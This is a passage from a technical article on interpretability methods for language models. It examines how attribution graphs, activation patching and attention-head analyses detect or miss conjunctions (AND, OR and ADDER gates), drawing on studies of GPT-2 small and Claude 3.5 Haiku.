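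These shares would be the same at any threshold low enough for the feature to be active. The table compares them with the credits that other methods give for the feature's activation.

| Threshold | Sources needed to keep the feature active | Edges | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | either one | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| 0.5 | the larger one | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.05, 0.15 | 1.2, 0.3 |
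| 1.0 | both | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The Shapley credits depend on the threshold, but they don't identify the gate. A feature with two edges of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 would also have Shapley credits of 0.6 and 0.6, even though either source alone would activate it.

Integrated gradients agrees with the edges if it accounts for the threshold. A JumpReLU has no derivative at its jump, so a program that averages the ordinary derivatives would count only the last sixth of the path, where the pre-activation is above 1. It would return 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2 instead of 1.2 because the jump is missing. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores the missing credit and gives 0.9 and 0.3. The split is 75% to 25% in both cases.

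This split follows from the proportionality axiom. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit must be proportional to its size. A threshold gate's output depends only on this sum when its two edges are treated as the inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality along with completeness, linearity and two other axioms. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality among the axioms of integrated gradients but not among those of Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value in which an absent input takes its baseline value.

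Proportionality comes from the theory of cost sharing, where the inputs might be investments. If one person puts $900,000 into a project and another puts in $300,000, dividing the returns 75% to 25% seems fair. But if the project needed at least $1 million to start, it needed both investors, and that split does not show this. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls proportionality desirable in computer vision, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that the axiom seems at first to suit cost sharing better than machine learning.

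An axiomatic proof does not by itself establish how to divide credit for the gate. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both descend from the Shapley value, and each is the only method that satisfies its own set of axioms. Yet integrated gradients divides the credit 75% to 25%, while Baseline Shapley divides it equally. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different results, and argued that this makes the usual appeal to its uniqueness meaningless.

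### Influence scores and pruning

Across an attribution graph, a small share at one gate becomes smaller at the next. Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to display by estimating each node's influence on the output along every path. They replace each edge with its absolute value, then divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that the edges entering each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry for a target and a source is the source's share of the target's input.

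Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, since each entry of A² adds up the products of the shares along all such paths. The influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence score is its entry in B for the output, averaged over the candidate outputs in proportion to their probabilities.

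In a chain of three gates, each with a threshold of 1, a feature N contributes 0.3 to the first gate, the first gate contributes 0.3 to the second, and the second contributes 0.3 to the third. Each gate also receives 0.9 from a separate partner feature. N's influence on the third gate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, while the third gate's partner has an influence of 75%.

Removing N leaves the first gate with 0.9, which is below its threshold, so the gate switches off. The second gate then also has only 0.9 and switches off, and so does the third. Removing N has the same effect on the third gate as removing a partner with 48 times N's influence. Shares multiply along a path and shrink at every gate, but if N is necessary for the first gate and each gate is necessary for the next, N is necessary for them all.

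Ameisen and colleagues then prune the nodes with the lowest scores. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary.

Whether pruning would keep N depends on the rest of the graph. For one acronym prompt, a cut-off of 70% left 27 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 90% left 137. The 28 nodes added between 70% and 80% share about 10% of the summed influence, or about 0.4% each, and the next 82 have about 0.1% each. The default's threshold for keeping a node therefore lies somewhere between those two levels. If the third gate supplied all of the output's input, N would probably stay, but an output usually gets input from many features. If the gate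 supplied a tenth of the input, N's influence on the output would be 0.16%. Its share of the summed influence would be even lower, because that sum counts every node along each path. Pruning would then probably remove N.

The remaining influence depends on the number of steps as well as the share passed on at each one. If each gate passes on 25%, two gates leave 6.3% of the influence and four leave 0.4%. Cross-layer transcoders can shorten these paths because a single feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

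Pruning can also remove a necessary input when several similar features supply it. Ameisen and colleagues often find several features that play the same role on a prompt, such as six that all promote a word starting with D, and they group these features by hand after pruning. Suppose six such features together supply N's 0.3 to the first gate, at 0.05 each. The gate's margin is 0.2, so it can lose any one of them but not all six. Each has a sixth of N's influence, about 0.26% at the third gate. Because pruning evaluates each feature separately, it could remove all six before anyone groups them.

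For long prompts, the omission can happen earlier. To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues can start at the output and repeatedly trace the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far. If the procedure stops before it reaches a low-scoring node, the graph will not include the edges into that node.

Pruning typically loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, and this figure also measures shares. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it by treating the pruned nodes as error terms, which still supply their contributions, so we can't infer that the model would keep 80% of its behaviour without those nodes. If N were among them, the third gate would switch off completely.

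### Edges as hypotheses

The shares of 75% and 25% correctly decompose the pre-activation, since 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 1.2. They also correctly predict the effect of small changes. Halving the smaller source lowers the pre-activation by 0.15, to 1.05, and the activation falls by the same amount. The prediction for the activation fails only when a change exceeds the margin. Ameisen and colleagues offer graphs as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by perturbing the original model, and do not claim that edges describe what happens beyond the margin.

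They also tested the influence scores. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence, which adds up all the paths from a feature to the output, predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

Ameisen and colleagues' tests of one feature's influence on another bear more directly on conjunctions. A necessary source with a small share of the influence should have a large effect when removed, while a redundant source should have high influence but little or no effect. In scatter plots for three prompts, they found relatively few pairs of features of either kind. This is evidence against influence scores often being badly wrong, though three prompts are a small sample. A source with 1.6% of the influence and a complete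 effect should be easy to see on such a plot, but one with 25% might not be. The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and effect doesn't show whether their sizes match, because it compares only their order. If every source had twice the effect that its influence suggested, as in an AND gate with two equal inputs, the correlation could still be perfect.

So the defence answers the objection that the edges are wrong, but the graph still doesn't identify the conjunction. A researcher has to think of it, then apply the margin test or remove sources in combination. Pruning makes this harder, because an experimenter who chooses what to test from the displayed graph has no reason to try removing a feature that was pruned from it.

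Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the model reaches "basketball" in the Michael Jordan prompt through two parallel paths, one from the sport and one from the player. When they suppressed either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features, the score for "basketball" fell sharply, while the other group of features changed less. This supports the claim that there are two parallel paths, but it doesn't show whether they form a conjunction. The same result could occur if the paths simply add up and each makes a large contribution, or if each path is useless without the other.

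## Telling AND from OR by intervention

Changing one input at a time can distinguish an AND from an OR, but only if the experimenter both removes inputs that are present and restores inputs that are missing. In language models, researchers usually do this by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and overwrite some of its activations with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two versions. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. For instance, if the behaviour is completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the corrupted prompt could be "The Louvre is in".

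Noising replaces activations in the clean run with corrupted ones. If the behaviour breaks, the replaced activations were necessary for it. Denoising replaces activations in the corrupted run with clean ones. If the behaviour returns, the clean activations were sufficient to restore it.

Suppose a component C has two inputs, A and B, which are both active on the clean prompt and both inactive on the corrupted one. If C is an AND gate:

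- Noising A leaves B active, but C needs both inputs, so it switches off. Noising B has the same effect, so noising finds both inputs.
- Denoising A leaves B inactive, so C stays off. Denoising B also changes nothing, so denoising finds neither input.

If C is an OR gate:

- Noising A leaves B active, which is enough to keep C on. Noising B also changes nothing, so noising finds neither input.
- Denoising A switches C on although B is still inactive. Denoising B does too, so denoising finds both inputs.

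The table adds the average of the two inputs, which both methods detect.

| C computes | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Noising A measures f(both) − f(second only), and denoising A measures f(first only) − f(neither). Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction contrast. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for any single component of a transformer, with the rest of the model in place of the second input. A gap between the noising and denoising effects therefore shows that a component interacts with something else that the corrupted prompt changed, but doesn't identify what that something is.

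The choice of corrupted prompt can narrow down which components patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects both words. But if the corrupted prompt keeps "Nobel" and replaces only "Peace", restoring "Peace" is enough to bring back "Prize". Denoising misses an input to an AND gate only when the corruption has also removed the other input.

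### The OR gate in ACDC

Automated searches ran into this problem early. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that looks for a circuit, the part of a model's computational graph that produces a given behaviour. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time by noising it. After each removal, it measures the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and the new ones. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays removed for the rest of the search.

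Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which output x and y, and an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is an OR gate. With both heads at 1, ACDC removes the first head's edge and leaves it out because the output doesn't change. Removing the second head's edge then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. The final circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and the search order determines which.

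HISP, a gradient-based method, found neither input. When both heads output 1, the ReLU receives −1, so small changes to either head's output have no effect and both gradients are zero. A third method, which learns a mask over the model's components, found one input along with some unnecessary parts. Conmy and colleagues thought there were many easy fixes, but that explaining real language models should come first.

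The circuit with one input reproduces the model's output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off. If they disabled the one head in the circuit, the other head would keep the gate on.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this asymmetry into a method for labelling edges. In their graphs, the nodes are model components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge carries the output of a sender to a receiver. They define three kinds of gate:

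- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the model's output only if all of its senders are present.
- In an OR gate, the receiver has its full effect if at least one sender is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately, so removing one reduces the receiver's effect.

Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover every edge of an ADDER gate, but only noising does so for an AND gate and only denoising for an OR gate. They prove it with the argument above, assuming for simplicity that the receiver connects directly to the output.

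The second corollary concerns the smallest faithful and smallest complete circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, and complete if removing it from the model eliminates the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs all AND and ADDER edges but only one input edge for each OR gate, since one input keeps an OR gate on. The smallest complete circuit needs all OR and ADDER edges but only one input edge for each AND gate, since removing one input switches an AND gate off. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to discard redundant inputs to OR gates.

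Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of these three gates. Some threshold gates fit this scheme badly. Suppose a feature turns on when at least two of its three inputs are present. Noising one input leaves two, so the feature stays on, and denoising one input restores only that one, so the feature stays off. Testing inputs individually would therefore miss all three, whether by noising or by denoising. The gate can be written as an OR of three ANDs, but the model has no components that correspond to those ANDs. A gate that requires one input to be absent does not fit the scheme at all.

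Chen and colleagues label the edges by running one search with noising and another with denoising. An edge is AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. They combine the two tests to find a single circuit containing all three kinds. In ACDC, for example, they add the changes in KL divergence from noising and denoising an edge, and compare the total with the threshold. This roughly doubles the computation of the search but avoids testing combinations of edges.

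The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and get mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about equal in size. But each circuit consists of the shared edges plus the edges only it contains, so two circuits of exactly equal size must give equal numbers of AND and OR edges, whatever the model computes.

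They checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if the first removal disables the gate. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage. For OR edges, removing one did little damage, but this is weaker evidence because the noising search had already skipped those edges because they had little effect.

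### What the combined search found

The experiments tested GPT-2 small on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In syntactic agreement, it completes "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges found by three search methods: ACDC, EAP (which estimates every edge's effect from gradients) and EdgePruning (which learns a mask over the edges).

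The combined search found more complete circuits. Removing them from GPT-2 small damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which uses gradients and so misses both inputs of an OR gate under noising.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds than the noising-only ones. On IOI, with 5,000 edges, two noising-only circuits found by EdgePruning differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did. This gap was 127 edges for ACDC and 15 for EAP. These results fit the idea that noising picks one input of each OR gate arbitrarily. However, the combined version of EdgePruning averages two separately learned masks, which would probably reduce random variation even in a model without OR gates.

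Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only circuits, and denoising-only circuits were less faithful, as the second corollary predicts. The exception was EAP, where combined circuits were clearly more faithful than noising-only ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a general gain in faithfulness, their contribution is mostly theoretical.

The share of each gate type depended on the search method:

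| Search method | Shares of AND, OR and ADDER edges |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Nearly equal |
| EAP | Markedly fewer OR edges |
| EdgePruning | Few AND or OR edges, mostly ADDER |

Chen and colleagues say the shares are nearly equal because ACDC keeps every edge above its threshold without ranking them. EdgePruning favours edges with large individual effects, which puts AND gates at a disadvantage. If a two-input AND gate contributes 0.8 to the output, Chen and colleagues assign 0.4 to each edge, although losing either edge would remove the whole 0.8. The same division of credit hides conjunctions in first-order attribution, and here it influences which edges the search keeps. The shares therefore can't be used directly to estimate how much of GPT-2's computation is conjunctive.

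ADDER gates affected the output much more than AND or OR gates, whose effects were similar to each other. In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. Chen and colleagues had not used the heads' functions to label the gates, so this pattern is some evidence that the labels reflect real differences.

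### What a gate between components means

An AND label on two components is a weaker claim than an AND label on two features. A transcoder feature combines its inputs in a single pre-activation, whereas an MLP that receives edges from two heads has thousands of neurons. Replacing one head's output changes everything the head sends to the MLP, and the experimenter measures the effect at the model's output. The AND label means the two heads' effects on that output depend on each other. It doesn't identify a neuron or feature that combines them, and the combination could happen in a later layer.

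Averaging over prompts can also hide gates. If a receiver acts as an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half, noising either input removes half of the average effect, and denoising either input restores half, because (AND + OR)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Chen and colleagues' procedure would then find the edges with both noising and denoising and label them ADDER, although the receiver doesn't add its inputs on any prompt.

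Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the AND and OR labels in *Navigating by Old Maps* to study whether a circuit found before fine-tuning can show which parts of a model to update. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task while trying to preserve performance on another, and counted conflicts between the two tasks' circuits. Counting shared components would overstate the conflict, because a task that uses a component in an OR gate can do without it. They therefore translated each circuit into logical clauses, where an OR gate becomes the clause "A or B" and an AND gate becomes two clauses, "A" and "B". A solver then counts the clauses that cannot all hold together.

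This translation has no clause for addition, so the researchers turned ADDER gates into OR gates in the circuit that the model should forget and into AND gates in the circuit that it should retain. This is cautious because it requires removing every input to forget a skill and keeping every input to preserve one. However, many of the ANDs and ORs in the conflict score were originally ADDER gates.

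In *Navigating by Old Maps*, the circuits moved considerably during training, especially in the attention layers. On an arithmetic task, updating only the 800 components in the original circuit worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 random components. Updating the circuit beat updating random components mainly on knowledge tasks that rely on MLPs. On a task of forgetting hazardous biology, updating the circuit gave a forgetting score of 0.736, against 0.716 for random components. For a pattern-copying skill that relies on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The paper does not test individual gates, but the movement of whole circuits suggests that researchers should recheck gate labels after fine-tuning.

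### Four runs for one pair

An experimenter can test a particular pair by measuring the four-run contrast while holding the rest of the model's input fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the sport features and the player features separately in their test of the Michael Jordan prompt, but that test lacks the run with neither group present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "basketball" leads that of another sport by 6 on the original prompt and by 3 after the removal of either group. The fourth run is still needed to tell whether the two groups combine as an AND or an OR.

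| Lead with neither group | Damage from removing both | Contrast | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | +3 | AND-like: the second removal does no further damage |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Additive |
| −3 | 9 | −3 | OR-like: each group partly covers for the other |

Researchers often report the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, which reverses the sign of the contrast, so a negative number means AND and a positive one means OR. The word "redundancy" adds to the confusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biology model, uses it to describe earlier tests of 20 feature pairs, in which removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the separate removals. A true backup would make the joint effect larger than that sum. By the four-run contrast, the reported pattern is AND-like, although it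 can also arise when the output has little further to fall.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that do most to copy the correct name to the output. The correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

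Results for other pairs are less orderly. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured the interaction between an attention head and an MLP in three cases in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three interactions were substantial, but the paper found no rule that predicted their signs. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The summed interactions on each prompt correlated only weakly with the shortfall left by single-neuron effects (0.20 and 0.18, respectively). The paper concludes that the interactions are mostly noise, which supports using single-neuron scores for ranking. But AND-like and OR-like pairs can cancel in a sum, so this result does not rule out strong conjunctions in individual pairs.

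The test is practical for a pair that a researcher already suspects. A graph with 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs, and each needs its own joint removal, so searching for unknown pairs requires methods that use less compute.

### Baselines, unusual activations and metrics

In language models, too, the contrast depends on the baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, the two rankings correlated at 0.919. With a corruption that changed the prompt more, the correlation fell to 0.509. The model and task were the same, but the larger change produced larger interactions. A corrupted prompt can also hide an interaction if it leaves one member of the pair unchanged, because replacing that member then does nothing and the contrast is zero.

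No baseline works best everywhere. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to find a circuit for completing Python documentation, trying both activations from corrupted prompts and zeros as baselines. The corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model. Zeros gave 177 edges and a much worse divergence of 3.35. But for two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly only with zeros.

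Setting activations to zero or to their average can also push a model into states it never reaches on real text. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer activations from a corrupted prompt, partly because they tend to stay closer to the usual range. Even so, a run with one member clean and the other corrupted may combine activations that no prompt would produce together, and a large contrast could then reflect a malfunction. Repeating the four runs with several baselines can guard against this, and the result is more trustworthy if the contrast keeps the same sign.

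A pair's contrast may also depend on which other components are ablated. In the IOI experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit.

Finally, some metrics make additive components appear to interact. Suppose a correct answer needs a lead of at least 1 logit over its rivals, and two components add 0.6 each. Their effects add in the logits, but accuracy goes from 0 to 1 only when both are present, so the pair looks like an AND gate. KL divergence has the opposite bias. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so removing two equal, additive contributions produces about four times the divergence of removing one. This is more than the sum of the two separate effects, so the pair looks like an OR gate. The difference between two logits avoids both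 problems, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree.

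## Conjunctions inside attention

A threshold can turn a sum into a conjunction, but an attention head can compute a conjunction without one because it multiplies information from two token positions. The position that receives information supplies a query vector, and each position that could send information supplies a key vector. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The higher the score, the more the key position contributes to the head's output.

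If x is the residual stream at the query position and y is the residual stream at the key position, the score is

s = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_QK y,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. (Most models also divide the score by a constant.) The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. Suppose a dictionary writes x as a sum of feature vectors uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and y as a sum of feature vectors vⱼ with activations bⱼ. Multiplying out gives

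s = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ),

with the sum running over every pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. Bias terms and reconstruction errors add similar products. The trained weights fix the number in brackets, so a term is zero unless both of its features are active.

The same feature can act on the query side or the key side. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature on the query side changes what a position attends to, while on the key side it changes how strongly later positions attend to that position.

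The Anthropic paper *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends attribution graphs to attention and gives an example with two pairs of features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query comes from the last "Mary" and the key from "Sue". The table shows the two pairs with invented numbers. Each entry is the product of the two features' activations and the weight between them.

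| Query feature | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" (activation 2) | Key feature "name of aunt/uncle" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" (activation 1) | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

The score is 6. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query lowers it to 2, removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key does the same, and removing both still leaves 2. The interaction contrast is 6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the term the two features share. For the two query features, the contrast is 6 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 0 because their contributions add. The product of a query feature and a key feature is graded, unlike a threshold gate, so halving either one halves their shared term.

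First-order credits don't show which query features interact with which key features. Gradient times input gives the two features on each side credits of 4 and 2, for a total of 12, twice the score of 6. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline halves each credit, so the total matches the score. But each method would give the same credits to a head whose four terms were 3, 1, 1 and 1, even though every feature in that head would interact with both features on the other side.

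Some terms do not need a feature at both positions. A bias on the query side is always present, so its product with a key feature depends only on that feature. In the "Mary Sue" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found such a term between the query bias and general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

### Competition between positions

A softmax converts the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over all positions the query can attend to, so the weights add up to 1 and a position can gain weight only if others lose it.

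Suppose "Sue" has one rival position. The two key features at "Sue" contribute 4 and 2 to its score, as before.

| Key features present at "Sue" | Score | Weight if the rival scores 4 | Weight if the rival scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| "Token after 'Mary'" only | 4 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" only | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.280 | −0.365 |

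The two features add in the attention score but interact in the attention weight. They behave somewhat like an AND when a competing token has a high score, because "Sue" needs both features to get clearly more weight than that token. If the competing score is low, either feature is nearly enough, so they behave somewhat like an OR.

Competition among keys can also produce an "and not" gate. In *HeadVis*, which introduces a tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head can attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B, just by scoring A's keys higher. It then attends to B only when B is present and A is not. They do not know how often heads do this, because they have studied one pair of positions at a time, which cannot reveal the competition.

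### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph freezes attention weights, so its edges describe only what the heads carried between positions. A feature that affected the outcome only by raising an attention weight gets no edge. Attribution may understate how much a threshold gate depends on an input, but in attention it can give a necessary input no credit.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeats what followed it. The original attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". It shows where the name came from but omits the match on "Aunt" that made this name the right one to copy.

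The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has a similar gap. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B, and the graph traced the answer to features for the letter "B" at option B. It didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct and therefore attended to that option rather than the other two. Kamath and colleagues say that missing attention information makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

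### QK attributions and head loadings

Their remedy has two parts. The first, QK attributions, named after the query and key, explains why a head attended where it did. The researchers train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and write the vector at each of the two positions as a sum of features, a bias and an error. They then multiply out the score as above and list the terms by size. If the model normalizes the residual stream before the head uses it, they first replace the normalization with a linear approximation.

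Head loadings connect these lists to the graph by measuring how much of each edge passes through each head. For a source feature with activation a(s) and decoder vector v(s), and a target feature with activation a(t) and decoder vector v(t), the loading of head h is

a(s) × a(t) × (v(t)ᵀ O_h V_h v(s)) × attention weight.

The matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head copies and how it writes the result into the residual stream. An edge's loadings add up to the part of the edge that passes through attention. A researcher can start from an important edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and look up those heads' QK attributions.

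This would be impractical in a graph made with transcoders, because its edges can span many layers. With ten heads in each of five intervening layers, and the option of bypassing each layer, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge passes through more than one head in succession. However, this means edges through MLPs are no longer linear. They warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

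QK attributions also explain the score, not the attention weight that the softmax computes from it. The method gives the scores at rival positions, including negative terms, but a person still has to search them for the ones that mattered. In models with rotary position embeddings, which are common, the matrix between query and key also depends on the two positions, so the features alone do not determine the score.

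### What the re-analysed prompts showed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the match on "Aunt" took two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attended to the preceding "Aunt" and copied information that marked Sally as an aunt's name. This attention came mainly from the product of a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt". Later heads, at the second "Aunt", then used the copied information to attend back to "Sally". Their attention scores combined a query for any name with a more specific query for the names of aunts and uncles.

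Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from only the score calculation, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts, which is good evidence that the match caused the copying. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They attribute this to other heads compensating for the altered ones. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

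On the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), suppressing "opposite" features in the query made Haiku much less likely to answer *grand* ("large"), and it began to predict synonyms of "small" such as *faible*. Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. If the two sets of features had contributed to the attention score only through their product, removing either would have changed the score equally. The difference suggests that they also interact with other features, although the interventions may have differed in strength.

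For the multiple-choice question, the main heads matched a query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with a key feature for "correct answer". The query bias also contributed, so these heads lean towards correct answers even in other contexts. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B while adding them to A or C, and they report that the results supported it. They could not fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for the year with features for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

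When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku says "Yes", and if the colour is red it says "No". Two groups of heads, called "concordance heads" and "discordance heads", compare the colour token directly with the "banana" token. The product of the yellow and banana features raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the product of red and banana does the reverse. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

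A single threshold feature that adds up separate inputs cannot make this comparison in general. For example, the parallelogram constraint prevents it from being active for a yellow banana and a red cherry but inactive for a red banana and a yellow cherry, because both pairs contain the same colours and fruits. A bilinear score can separate the pairs in one step by giving the first two combinations positive weights and the other two negative weights.

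On the yellow prompt, adding a red feature to the query of these heads and suppressing a yellow one changed the answer to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest this may be a conjunction across heads, in which several concordance heads test different aspects of a statement and Haiku answers "Yes" only if all of them indicate a match. But in further interventions, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head changed the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. A strict conjunction would not let one concordance head produce a "Yes" by itself, although the scaled output may exceed the head's normal range. The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23.

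### The same heads on other text

One prompt shows only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. Across the examples they studied, the head matched content that the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce such content. Its attention scores followed this pattern in a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue, but used entirely different features. Key features that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream became similar after multiplication by the head's key matrix. The researchers think the head may implement one general behaviour, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

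A more exact test examined a head that attends to things that do not belong together. It used 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were all in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was almost orthogonal to the keys of other cities (+0.01).

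In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27. The Zambia features attracted attention only with a suitable query, which one could not have inferred from the token "a" alone.

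Attributions for individual prompts can miss conditions under which a head attends. One head joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and its attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown.

### Reducing the number of pairs

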